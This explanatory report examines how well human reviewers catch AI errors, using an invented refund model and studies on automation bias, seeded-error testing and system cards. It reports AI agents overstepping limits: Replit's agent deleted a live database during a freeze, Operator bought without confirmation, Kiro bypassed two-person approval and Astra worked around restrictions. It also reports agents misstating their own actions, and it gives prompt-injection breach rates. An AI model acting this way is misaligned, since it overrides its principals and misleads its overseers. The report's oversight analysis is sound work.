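Anthropic's usage data point in the same direction but are hard to interpret. Users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, but most commands are safe, and a perfect reviewer would also approve nearly all of them. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they evidently can refuse an agent when deciding what it should do next. But a rejected plan may only mean that the user wanted something slightly different, so 39% isn't a catch rate either.

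Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But a language model graded the harm, and because users had chosen their own mode, those who kept manual approval may have been doing different work.

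Anthropic had a commercial interest in the outcome. It also chose clearly dangerous commands, the kind its classifier targets, and did not report how many harmless commands the classifier stopped in the experiment, although a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. These problems cast more doubt on the classifier's 89% than on the testers' 13.6%, because a false alarm rate would not change how often the testers clicked "approve". Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have gone through.

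### Actions that are not obviously wrong

The figure was very different in an independent test of an earlier version of the check, where the check missed 81% of the unsafe actions. The test, reported by Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, covered 253 actions that changed something on the system. It used AmPermBench, a benchmark they built of 128 tasks in which the user's aim is clear but the request doesn't say how far the agent may go.

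Part of the reason was that the check automatically allowed edits to files inside the project, which made up 93 of the 253 actions. When a command was unavailable, agents often got the same result by editing a file. Among the 160 actions it examined, the check still missed 70.3% of the unsafe ones and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones.

Anthropic reported a miss rate of 17% for that version. Ji and colleagues say this figure comes from real traffic, whereas *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) traces it to a curated set of 52 actions. If it came from 52 actions, about nine were missed, and the true rate could plausibly have been between 9% and 30%.

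Ji and colleagues tested an older version on deliberately ambiguous tasks, so their benchmark does not contradict the later 89%. It shows that an automated check, like a person, has no single catch rate. No people took part, so it can't show whether a reviewer would have caught what the check missed.

A smaller experiment tested people on more everyday ambiguous actions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people who did not work in software to supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. For example, it bought a $25 airport lounge pass and read the user's bank transactions to help with a travel budget.

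Participants who had to approve every action stopped 59.6% of the seven that went too far. In another group, a model allowed eight actions by itself and sent ten to the person, including all seven that went too far. These participants still approved 46% of the seven, even though they should have refused most of the requests they saw. A third group wrote their own rules beforehand and stopped only about 40%, mainly because most of their rules required the agent to ask for approval, which they then gave.

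Some apparent misses reflect disagreement about what counts as an error. Of the participants who reviewed every action, 88% let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, while only 21% let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. Many people would welcome the phone call, and excluding it raises the group's catch rate to about 68%.

The same group also blocked 5.9% of the actions that the task required. A refund clerk who rejected sound proposals at that rate would add about 578 wrong decisions a month, nearly three times as many as the model makes. Yan used a scripted simulation that took about 11 minutes and involved no real money or accounts, so both rates could differ considerably in real work. Yan also assigned some late recruits only to the group that wrote rules, which makes comparisons with that group less reliable.

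### Errors that leave no visible sign

Programmers may catch few errors even when they try to check. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it had a defect that made the supplied tests fail, with a comment explaining the problem. In the last two, it had a defect that the supplied tests did not reveal. Participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions.

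The reviewers readily noticed the visible defects but fixed only 28 of the 71 silent ones (39%). In 65 of those 71 cases they did more than run the compulsory tests, so laziness doesn't explain the result. They had difficulty choosing a check that could reveal the defect.

One of the tasks resembled the refund function. The agent had to total a member's charges, and its code ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. Neither rerunning the supplied example nor testing a cancelled charge would expose this, but testing a charge together with an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. Across all the silent defects, participants checked something relevant to the requirements in 40 cases and produced evidence of the defect in 35. In five of those 35, they looked at the evidence but did not realise what it meant. In four more, they recognised the defect but failed to fix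 it.

Participants were also poor judges of their own success. They rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 defects they failed to fix, so a manager would learn very little by asking reviewers how sure they are. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on cases where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the rest, although some of the extra time must have gone into the repair.

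The average of 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted. Participants fixed 75% of the defects in the easiest task and 8% in the hardest. They were aged 19 to 35 and worked on short tasks, every third of which contained a silent defect. Professional programmers might find fewer defects because they have larger programs to read, or more because they know their own code.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of web-browsing agents, run at Microsoft Research with 12 participants each. In the first, participants supervised an agent through three tasks at once. One task was to work out what a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and 10 of 12 completed attempts gave the wrong answer. The most common reason, which occurred six times, was that the agent could not find the price for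 a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed this, but none of them arrived at the right answer.

In the second study, participants saw a finished answer and a summary of how the agent had reached it, then judged whether the answer was correct. They identified 36 of 69 wrong answers (52%). The rate was 39% with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with text that linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each kind of summary was used with different tasks, so task difficulty may explain part of the variation. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

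The third study compared the existing interface with a new one based on the list of requirements and assumptions. Participants found errors faster with the new interface, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. Studies with 12 people can't measure a modest improvement precisely, so the new interface may improve accuracy a little. The increase in misplaced confidence is a reason not to judge a review screen by how much its users like it.

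### What the measured rates would mean for refunds

The last column of this table applies each catch rate to the refund model's 200 monthly errors. It shows the errors that would remain if the clerk did as well as the people in the experiment:

| Experiment | Reviewers | How common errors were | Catch rate | Errors remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One command per session | 13.6% | 173 |
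| Dissanayake and colleagues, silent defects | 36 programmers | 2 tasks in 6, plus 2 with visible defects | 39% | 121 |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, second study | 12 technology company employees | 6 answers in 9 | 52% | 96 |
| Yan, requests chosen by a model | 44 people outside software | 7 requests in 10 | 54% | 92 |
| Yan, approval of every action | 34 people outside software | 7 actions in 18 | 59.6% | 81 |

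Reviewers caught the smallest share of errors in the experiment where errors were rarest. This could be a coincidence, because the tasks differ in many other ways, and people in Yan's experiment did no better when a larger share of requests was wrong. But the refund model errs once in 50 proposals, which is closer to the error rate in Anthropic's experiment than to those in the others. A retailer that relied on the published studies to assume its clerk would catch 50% or 60% of errors would probably be too optimistic.

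### Whether people and AI do better together

Other studies compare people working with AI to people alone and AI alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), the first large summary of this research, covered 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) summarized 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI.

Each result is a Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53), but worse than people or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.35). If scores follow a bell curve, the average combination scores at about the 36th percentile of the stronger party working alone. The corresponding figures in 2024 were 0.64 and −0.23.

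The second comparison matters more to the retailer, but it is based on only 171 results, because few experiments measure the AI alone. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and Vaccaro and colleagues checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage. The experiments covered creative work as well as decisions, and their results varied greatly. Still, the new summary shows the same pattern as the old one, although the two have almost no studies in common.

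*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that the average in the 2024 data combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI at the task, the combination outperformed both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). In the invented example, clerks working alone err in 3% of cases and the model in 2%, so the retailer is in the second group. Bainbridge called this situation an "impossible task" for the human monitor.

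Some combinations of a person and a model perform better than either alone. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people decided how much stock to order after a language model had used the output of a conventional ordering algorithm. Averaged over three test cases, they scored about 10% higher than the better of the person without the language model and the language model without the person. Choosing a quantity gave people more room to contribute than a choice between "approve" and "reject" would have.

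The best evidence from real work comes from breast cancer screening. Hernström and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Digital Health*, report on MASAI, a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women. In one half of the trial, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is usual. In the other half, software gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas. Two radiologists then read the mammograms with the highest scores, and one read the rest. The group screened with the software had 6.4 cancers found per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the other group, and needed 44% fewer readings. Its false alarm rate was slightly higher, at 1.5% compared with 1.4%.

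In MASAI, the radiologists examined every image themselves, and the software helped decide where a second reader would be most useful. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results in experiments where people and AI handled different parts of a task, though they warn that this is a correlation. MASAI compared radiologists working with and without the software. It did not test the software alone, so it doesn't show that the combination did better than both the radiologists alone and the software alone.

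### Invented citations and malicious code

Court filings show that people can also miss errors that no researcher planted. In 2023, lawyers in the New York case *Mata v. Avianca* filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether the decisions were real, and it answered that they were. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. By the end of 2025, the researcher Damien Charlotin had recorded hundreds of such filings in a public database.

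Cases in which lawyers filed citations invented by an AI model don't provide a catch rate, because nobody counts the invented citations that lawyers find and remove before filing. But they show that reviewers can miss easy-to-check errors even when they have a personal stake. A citation is about the easiest thing in a brief to check, because lawyers can search for it in a legal database, and these lawyers risked a fine and their reputations.

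Avianca's lawyers did catch the error. They looked for the decisions and told the court they couldn't find them. Review also worked in tests by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026, when the maintainer of a software project refused malicious code from an agent. In both cases, the reviewers were judging something that someone else wanted accepted, and they didn't need to get the work finished themselves. A refund clerk with a queue to clear does need to finish the work, and so has a reason to approve what comes up for review.

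### Conditions for a higher catch rate

A recent failure makes people more careful, but perhaps not for long. When a silent defect came immediately after a visible one, Dissanayake and colleagues' participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. The second group had only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. The refund clerk sees about 49 correct proposals for every wrong one, so if the clerk's care drops in a similar way, the effect of noticing one error will have worn off long before the next.

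Reviewers who are more skilled in the work itself also catch more errors. Beginners in Python fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) found a similar pattern among 27 radiologists who were given suggestions that supposedly came from AI. When the suggestions were correct, radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80% of images correctly. When they were wrong, the least experienced classified about 20% correctly, and the most experienced still only about 46%.

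Radiologists therefore produced one of the best results and one of the worst. In MASAI, the software's score affected how many radiologists read an image, and a radiologist still read the images with low scores. In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, radiologists saw a suggested answer to the question they had to decide. The refund model's proposals are much more like those suggestions than like MASAI's scores.

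Reviewers also benefit when a system's confidence shows where it is likely to be wrong. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), people received advice from several AI systems, each correct 66% of the time. They gained more from the systems whose confidence better separated correct answers from wrong ones, a property called discrimination. Reviewers can therefore do better with one model than another with the same error rate, which is another reason to measure discrimination as well as accuracy.

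Feedback may be the most promising condition, though the evidence is tentative. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results halfway through. Participants fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first half and 51% in the second. More of their checks were relevant, and they were better at recognising what the results of those checks meant, though they did not check more often. Everybody received the feedback, so practice could account for some of the improvement.

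Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, looked for the same effect in the 74 studies behind the 2024 summary. Only 10 of them told participants the right answer after each case. In those 10, people and AI together did slightly better than the stronger of the two alone (*g* = 0.12), while in the others they did slightly worse (*g* = −0.17). Neither figure is clearly different from zero.

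The contrast was larger when the AI also explained its output, with a *g* of 0.30 when reviewers got feedback and −0.31 when they did not. Reviewers who never find out which explanations were wrong can't learn which ones to believe. But only 24 results combined explanations with feedback, and no study varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between the studies may explain the contrast.

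Berger and colleagues conclude that most experiments understate how well people could do, because a typical participant had one session, about 30 cases and no chance to learn from mistakes. The criticism is fair, but many workplaces don't give people a chance to learn from mistakes either. The refund clerk handles thousands of cases each month. If nobody tells the clerk which approvals were wrong, the clerk will hear only about the errors that customers complain about, and a customer who received money by mistake is unlikely to complain.

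## How to design and test the review step

When a clerk catches too few errors, the design of the job may be the cause. The retailer chooses which proposals the clerk sees, what else appears on the screen and how much time the clerk has for each case, and all of these can affect the catch rate.

### What to put in front of a person

Asking a person to approve every action gives them the most chances to stop a mistake, but the least time to review each action. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but 3% of single permission requests. Neither figure measures the share of errors users catch, so the difference is a reason to try plan approval but doesn't prove that it catches more errors.

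An agent may also depart from its approved plan, so somebody still has to check what it did. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do.

The refund model makes one proposal per request, so there is no plan to approve. The retailer could instead group related proposals, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest for agents. If forty customers report the same leaking kettle, a clerk who sees all forty proposals together can easily notice that the model proposed refusing three of the refunds.

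Another option is to send a person only the cases where the model seems unsure. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how to choose a rule for this. The organisation runs the agent on representative cases and looks for the cheapest rule that reaches its reliability target. It then freezes the rule and tests it on new cases. The researchers, most of them at Scale AI, tried this on 750 audits of patient records. GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases by itself and Sonnet 5 in 72.5%, but to reach 76%, GPT-5.4 needed a person to review 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%. On 10,000 cases a month, that would be a difference of 960 reviews between two models with nearly the same accuracy on their own.

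Both shares are surprisingly high, since a perfect reviewer who checked cases at random could raise 72.5% to 76%, on average, by looking at about 13% of them. The extra review presumably provides a statistical safety margin, makes up for an imperfect reviewer's mistakes, or both. The retailer's target of 99.8% is much stricter than 76%, so it shouldn't assume that reviewing only uncertain cases will be cheap.

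A random sample is better for measuring errors than for preventing them. If a clerk checks 200 proposals chosen at random, only about 4 of the month's 200 errors will be among them. The EDPS adds that sampling usually happens after decisions have taken effect, and that it doesn't protect people whose cases aren't picked. But a random sample includes cases nobody thought were risky, so the retailer needs a small one whatever else it reviews.

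### Irreversible actions need a barrier outside the model

In January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, an agent that uses a web browser. Before adding safeguards, OpenAI tried the model on 100 typical tasks and found 13 errors, according to the *Operator System Card* (2025). Five of them were hard to reverse or possibly severe, such as an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date. OpenAI therefore wanted the model to ask the user before it bought anything or sent an email. In a test of 607 tasks, it asked in 92% of the cases where it should have.

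A Washington Post columnist soon found an exception, described in an article that the NZ Herald republished. The columnist asked Operator to find the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery and logged it in to grocery services that held saved credit cards. A few minutes after the columnist walked away from the computer, the credit card app showed a purchase. Operator had bought eggs for $13.19, or about $31 with fees and a tip, without asking for confirmation. OpenAI said that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards.

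If the refund model had to ask a clerk before each of 10,000 decisions but asked only 92% of the time, 800 decisions would take effect without review. OpenAI estimated that confirmations reduced the risk from mistakes by about 90%. Because that is so close to 92%, the estimate seems to include few cases in which users are asked and approve the mistake anyway.

The Replit database deletion in July 2025 had a similar cause. Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur, was testing Replit's coding agent and had declared a code freeze, meaning nothing in the live system should change. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent still deleted the live database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. It then told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data manually. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation described a rollback that covered database changes.

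In both cases, the safeguard worked only if the model behaved correctly. Operator had to identify when to request confirmation, and Replit's agent had to follow the freeze. A barrier outside the model would work even if the model erred. For example, the retailer's payment system could require the clerk's own login for every refund, and the model's database account could be set up without permission to delete anything. After the incident, Replit's chief executive announced a barrier of this kind, an automatic separation between development and live databases.

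Some safeguards fall in between. On certain websites, Operator's "watch mode" paused it whenever the user became inactive or left the page. On a grocery site, this might have prevented the egg purchase. Claude Code has a category of actions, such as sending secrets outside the organisation, that its automated check should never approve. But the classifier behind this check can fail to recognise such an action, so withholding the permission altogether is safer.

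### What the reviewer needs

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) lists four conditions for an effective reviewer. The reviewer needs causal power, which is the ability to change the outcome, and epistemic access, which means knowing enough about the situation to see the risk and what to do about it. They also need self-control, which is the ability to stay attentive and carry out a decision, and fitting intentions, which means wanting to prevent harm. Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three together amount to moral responsibility. A clerk who lacks any of those three therefore can't fairly be blamed for a wrong refund.

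Epistemic access requires evidence that does not come from the model, because an agent's account of its own actions can be wrong. Operator wrongly reported the total for the eggs as $19.68, and Replit's agent was wrong about the rollback. In the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, one participant believed an agent's log entry about adding three items to a shopping cart, although the browser showed only two. The refund clerk should see the customer's original message, the order record and the courier's tracking data, and ordinary software should fetch them without passing them through the model.

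Reviewers can have the formal power to refuse a model's output but be unable to use it in practice. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much help they got. Advisers could override it, but the EDPS reports that they had too much work and too little training, and that some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. Reviewers in that position may stop feeling involved. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment with a drone crash in which participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash than participants who had one.

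Some participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study wanted more options than accepting or rejecting. The refund clerk could also have buttons to change the amount, ask the customer a question or pass the case to a senior colleague.

Reviewers should also be able to reject an output without extra work or penalty. Sterz and colleagues warn that people who must file a report after each override may let bad outputs through to avoid it. If the refund software requires a written reason for every rejection but none for an approval, a tired clerk will approve. Targets can have the same effect. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, staff officially reviewed automated debt notices to welfare recipients, but the EDPS reports that many processed them without proper review because managers rewarded volume.

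Reviewers may also favour their employer even when they have no target to meet. The EDPS describes experiments by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. The professionals were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones, and tended to put the company's interests first. A refund clerk may likewise be slow to notice wrongful refusals, since these save the retailer money. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that nobody review output if they benefit from its approval, which would rule out a bonus for clearing the queue.

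The job itself also affects a reviewer's intentions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) argues that motivating and satisfying work makes good intentions more likely, though it can't guarantee them. Sterz and colleagues mention the problem of people in badly designed jobs overriding correct outputs to feel needed.

Finally, reviewers need training that includes real failures. The EDPS cites research in which exposure to failures during training reduced automation bias. The retailer already has suitable examples in the wrong proposals from its acceptance test.

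### How much time review takes

The time needed is the number of cases multiplied by the time per case. The last column is based on an invented but fairly generous figure of five hours of attentive review per clerk per day, 21 days a month.

| Time per case | Hours a month for 10,000 cases | Clerks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 833 | 7.9 |
| 2 minutes | 333 | 3.2 |
| 1 minute | 167 | 1.6 |
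| 20 seconds | 56 | 0.5 |

A retailer that assigns half of one clerk's time to reviewing cases limits each review to about twenty seconds, whatever its written procedure requires.

It could use the same 56 hours to spend two minutes on each of 1,667 cases. Suppose the clerk catches 15% of errors at twenty seconds per case and 80% at two minutes. Spending twenty seconds on every case stops 30 of the 200 errors. If the clerk instead spends two minutes on each of the 500 gift-card orders and 1,167 other cases chosen at random, the clerk sees about 156 errors and stops about 125 of them. The other 75 get through. About 44 of those are in proposals that nobody reviews, so even a perfect reviewer could not meet the limit of 20 in 56 hours.

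A second reviewer helps less when both reviewers miss the same errors. If two clerks each catch 80% of the 200 errors independently, together they miss 4%, or 8 errors. If each still catches 80% but 30 of the errors leave no trace on the screen, both miss those 30, and together they miss about 31. The EDPS notes that two reviewers can work in sequence or in parallel, and that parallel reviewers who can't see each other's decisions are less likely to copy a mistake. Both arrangements double the review hours, so the retailer would probably reserve a second review for large payments.

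### Testing the reviewer with seeded errors

The EDPS describes how airports test security screeners with Threat Image Projection, software that inserts fictional threats into X-ray screening at unpredictable moments and immediately shows screeners whether they caught them. The retailer can test its reviewers the same way by deliberately inserting wrong refund proposals.

The best seeded errors are mistakes the model has made, because invented ones may be too obvious. If the retailer has to invent errors, it can use a procedure that *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) suggests for testing AI judgement in science. Someone establishes the right answer independently, keeps a verified copy and then introduces a single known error, because if a proposal contained two, the retailer could not tell which one the clerk had noticed.

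The seeded errors should also occur in the same proportions as real ones. Three quarters of the model's errors involve gift cards, so 75 of every 100 seeded errors should too. A clerk who catches 90% of gift-card errors and 50% of the rest would then score 80%, which is also the share of real errors the clerk would catch. If the test split the errors evenly between the two kinds, the clerk would score only 70%. People can only seed kinds of error they already know about, so even a perfect score is no evidence that the clerk would notice a new kind.

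A seeded error must do no harm if a reviewer approves it. In Anthropic's experiment, the dangerous command never ran, even when a reviewer approved it. The retailer could make its seeded errors from closed cases with new names and dates, and have the payment software discard them.

Fifty seeded errors a month would raise the share of wrong proposals from 2% to about 2.5%. Adding 1,000 would give a precise result quickly, but about one proposal in nine would then be wrong, which might make a clerk much more alert than usual. It is better to take two months to reach 100.

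For each seeded error, the retailer should record:

- whether the clerk stopped it, and for what reason
- how long the clerk took
- how far into the shift it appeared
- what evidence was on the screen

The clerk's reason for rejecting a proposal matters because a clerk who rejects it over an irrelevant detail has not found the error. The retailer also needs to count false alarms, since a clerk who rejected everything would catch every seeded error. If a clerk catches 80% of errors but wrongly rejects 1% of correct proposals, they reject about 258 real proposals a month, 98 of which were correct. Experts could recheck all 258 in about 22 hours.

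Suppose the clerk catches 80 of 100 seeded errors. The true catch rate could be higher or lower, and the 95% confidence interval, by a method known as Wilson's, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

where p is the share caught, n is the number of seeded errors and z is 1.96. This gives a true rate between about 71% and 87%. Between 27 and 58 of the model's 200 monthly errors would therefore get through, so the retailer can be fairly confident that this clerk does not keep it within the limit of 20. To put the whole interval above 90%, the clerk would have to catch at least 96 of the 100.

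*Known Good, Known Bad* also recommends comparing reviewers' performance under ordinary conditions with their performance in an explicit audit, where they know they are looking for errors. If the clerk catches 80% of errors in an audit but only 40% on a normal day, the problem is probably attention or workload. If the clerk catches 40% in both, better evidence or training is more likely to help than extra breaks.

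### Whether to test staff without telling them

The best argument for testing staff secretly is that a test they know about in detail measures how they behave when they expect one. But secret testing is workplace surveillance, and staff who discover it may reasonably conclude that their employer is trying to catch them out. Anthropic's testers had at least signed up for a study, but the refund clerk has not agreed to be tested.

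A reasonable compromise is to tell staff that seeded errors exist, why the retailer uses them and who sees the results, but not when the errors will appear. Knowing this may make clerks a little more careful all the time, which is welcome while the testing continues. If the testing stops, the measured rate may no longer apply.

Mitchell and colleagues warn that managers may reuse monitoring data to judge individual performance, and that a measure becomes less reliable once people work towards it. A clerk whose pay depended on catching seeded errors could reject more proposals. Small samples are another reason not to rank individuals. If four clerks share 100 seeded errors and one catches 20 of 25, that clerk's true rate could be anywhere from 61% to 91%.

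However, ignoring a clerk who misses nearly everything would be hard to justify. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a clerk who misses errors could be given a break, a different task or retraining. The EDPS wants organisations to look for causes in the system before blaming the operator for a failure. If most clerks miss the same seeded error, the cause is more likely to be the screen than the clerks.

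### Keeping the skill alive

The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* recommends that reviewers regularly practise without the system, as pilots practise flying without the autopilot, to keep their skills from fading. Its example is a lawyer who, after two years of checking contracts drafted by AI, may stop noticing what is missing from them. The article also recommends that rules require a demonstrated ability to override a system.

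The article is an opinion piece, and there is little direct evidence. Mitchell and colleagues cite early findings of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but writing essays differs greatly from deciding refunds. They also consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise. This explains why oversight is harder, but it does not show that people will fail to adapt.

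The retailer can find out whether its clerks' own error rate is rising by having them decide 200 random requests a month without the model. At five minutes each, this takes about 17 hours a month, gives the clerks practice, and produces 2,400 decisions over a year. If experts decide the same requests, the retailer can also use those requests to check the model. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating staff between work with and without AI, partly to prevent fatigue, so the retailer should divide the 200 requests among all its clerks, not only the most experienced.

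Clerks can also record their own decision before they see the model's. Sterz and colleagues explain that a judge who first sees a high risk score for a defendant tends to notice information that fits it. Deciding first avoids this and leaves a record of how often clerks change their minds. However, the clerk has to do the whole job, so the model saves no time on that case. People also tend to like such systems less. Deciding first would take about 42 hours a month for the 500 gift-card orders, which seems worthwhile because the model gets three in ten of them wrong.

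### When software should check before a person, or instead of one

Ordinary software should replace the person for any check it can do exactly. It can confirm that an order exists and that the refund does not exceed the price paid, and its accuracy does not drop over the day. A clerk who repeats these checks has less time for the customer's message.

It is harder to decide whether software or the clerk should do checks that involve judgement. In Anthropic's experiment, an automated check stopped 89% of dangerous commands, and testers caught about 5% of those it missed. If an automated check stopped the same share of refund errors, 22 a month would reach the clerk, or about one in 450 proposals. If the clerk caught 5% of those, a month of full-time review would stop about one error. The retailer would do better to end routine approval and give the clerk the gift-card orders and the 200 unaided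 decisions. But refund mistakes are usually subtler than obviously dangerous commands, so the retailer would have to measure the share of refund errors that the check and the clerk each catch before relying on this calculation.

The main argument for keeping a human reviewer is that software only checks for problems someone has already thought of. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) studied 22 incidents in an agent system that ran 4,286 automated tests. Most of the tests kept passing during the incidents, and people who looked at the product as users discovered about 70% of the incidents. That figure overstates the human advantage because the study selected failures that the tests had missed. But the system's operators also spent half an hour a week looking at the product, with no programming allowed, and kept finding problems that the tests did not.

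A follow-up, *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026), describes an automated observer that checks for every known type of failure each day. Earlier incidents had gone unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. The observer caught none of the four failures that the researchers had held back to test it, though with so few cases the true catch rate could still be as high as 53%. The researchers now use software to check for failures they have seen before and people to look for new ones. The retailer could likewise have software check for known gift-card errors and have an employee spend half an hour a week submitting test claims as a customer would.

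A person may also be worth keeping for rare, high-stakes decisions, even when the law doesn't require one. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, although its testers did much worse than its automated check. This can still make sense because an engineer who approves three such changes a week can spend half an hour on each and ask a colleague about anything odd, which a clerk with 10,000 refunds to approve has no time to do.

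## How to tell users what the model cannot do

In the retailer's acceptance test, the model got three in ten proposals wrong on gift-card orders and about one in 190 on other orders. The clerk knows only what the screen shows, which on many commercial assistants is a line such as "AI can make mistakes". To use the test results, the clerk needs a limitation statement, a written account of where, how often and how the system fails.

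### How a limitation gets lost

Information about a model's failures starts with its developer and may pass through a software supplier, the retailer's IT department and a manager before it reaches the clerk. Liao and Wortman Vaughan (2023), in *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs*, point out that these parties may be talking about different things. The developer describes the model it released. The supplier may have trained that model further or given it new instructions. The retailer uses a finished application with its own filters and tools, so a statement that is true of the model may be false of the application.

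OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test of agents in workplace software, such as email and sales tools, made difficult by ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. Astra made unauthorised transactions at a rate of 6.8%, which fell to 4.3% when the agent also had a confirmation policy, a set of instructions on when to stop and ask the user. Suppose a software company builds a refund agent on Astra with its own instructions and no confirmation policy. The relevant figure is now 6.8%, but the company's brochure gives neither number. A manager at a retailer that uses the agent reads the brochure and tells the clerks that the system uses one of the best models available, and that they should still be careful. Nobody has said anything untrue, but the clerks never hear about the rate, the test conditions or the missing policy.

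Updates can also make a model worse in some respects. OpenAI brought GPT-6 Luna to the free version of ChatGPT on 7 October 2026, and later that month replaced it with a version that gives shorter and less flattering answers. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that the version of 29 October made more factual errors than its predecessor on all six of OpenAI's measures, though fewer than the model from August. OpenAI disclosed this in an appendix to the system card, where the error rates appear only in a chart. Both versions are called GPT-6 Luna, so anyone who wrote "tested with GPT-6 Luna" in their records on 8 October could not tell from the name that the note was out of date three weeks later.

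Some limitations never appear in a developer's documents because they arise only when somebody sets the system up. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu et al., 2026), a study of 695 reported incidents, concluded that what people could know, see, stop and undo when an agent failed depended on how the agent was deployed as well as on the model. In one incident, Amazon's Kiro agent, assigned to fix a bug, inherited an engineer's elevated access, bypassed a rule that two people must approve changes, and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about thirteen hours. No system card could have included the fact that this engineer's access was too broad. Incident reports rarely record what users saw or were told, so the study is a poor guide to how common each failure is. Still, a deployer evidently has to write part of the limitation statement itself.

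### Model cards and system cards

Developers' habit of publishing a model's limitations goes back to *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2019), which proposed a short document for every trained model. The document would cover the model's intended uses, the uses to avoid, the data and measures used to test it, and how well it worked for different groups of people. The paper's two examples were a model that detects smiles in photographs, with its errors broken down by age and gender, and a model that scores comments for toxicity. Each model did one job, so a few pages could cover where it failed.

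The system cards that developers now publish are much longer. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, one model released with two levels of safeguards, has more than 200 pages. Many of them concern whether the model could escape supervision, or help somebody make a weapon or break into computers. Developers have good reasons to publish this, but it isn't what a refund clerk needs to know.

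A failure rate is most useful to a deployer when it is reported with the conditions under which it was measured. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic broke down successful prompt injections against Opus 4.6 by setting, number of attempts and safeguards. In a restricted coding environment, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts. In a graphical interface with safeguards on, the breach rate reached 57.1% by the 200th attempt. A deployer can respond by keeping the model away from graphical interfaces or by limiting how often anyone can attempt an attack.

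### Two system cards from autumn 2026

OpenAI published its Astra card on 3 September 2026, two days after Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. They report limitations in very different forms:

| Model and limitation | What the developer reports | What a deployer could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Astra, unauthorised transactions | 6.8% without the confirmation policy, 4.3% with it | Include the policy, and put a limit on payments outside the model |
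| Astra, working around a warning or access restriction | 19% of runs at the highest reasoning effort | Withhold the permission instead of relying on a warning |
| Astra, prompt injection | 8.5% within 15 attempts per scenario | Limit attempts and test its own system |
| Astra, factual errors | A chart, and "substantially fewer" than the previous model | Little, without a test of its own |
| Mythos 5.1, factual errors | A net score of 0.57 without access to documents | Little, if the model works from documents |
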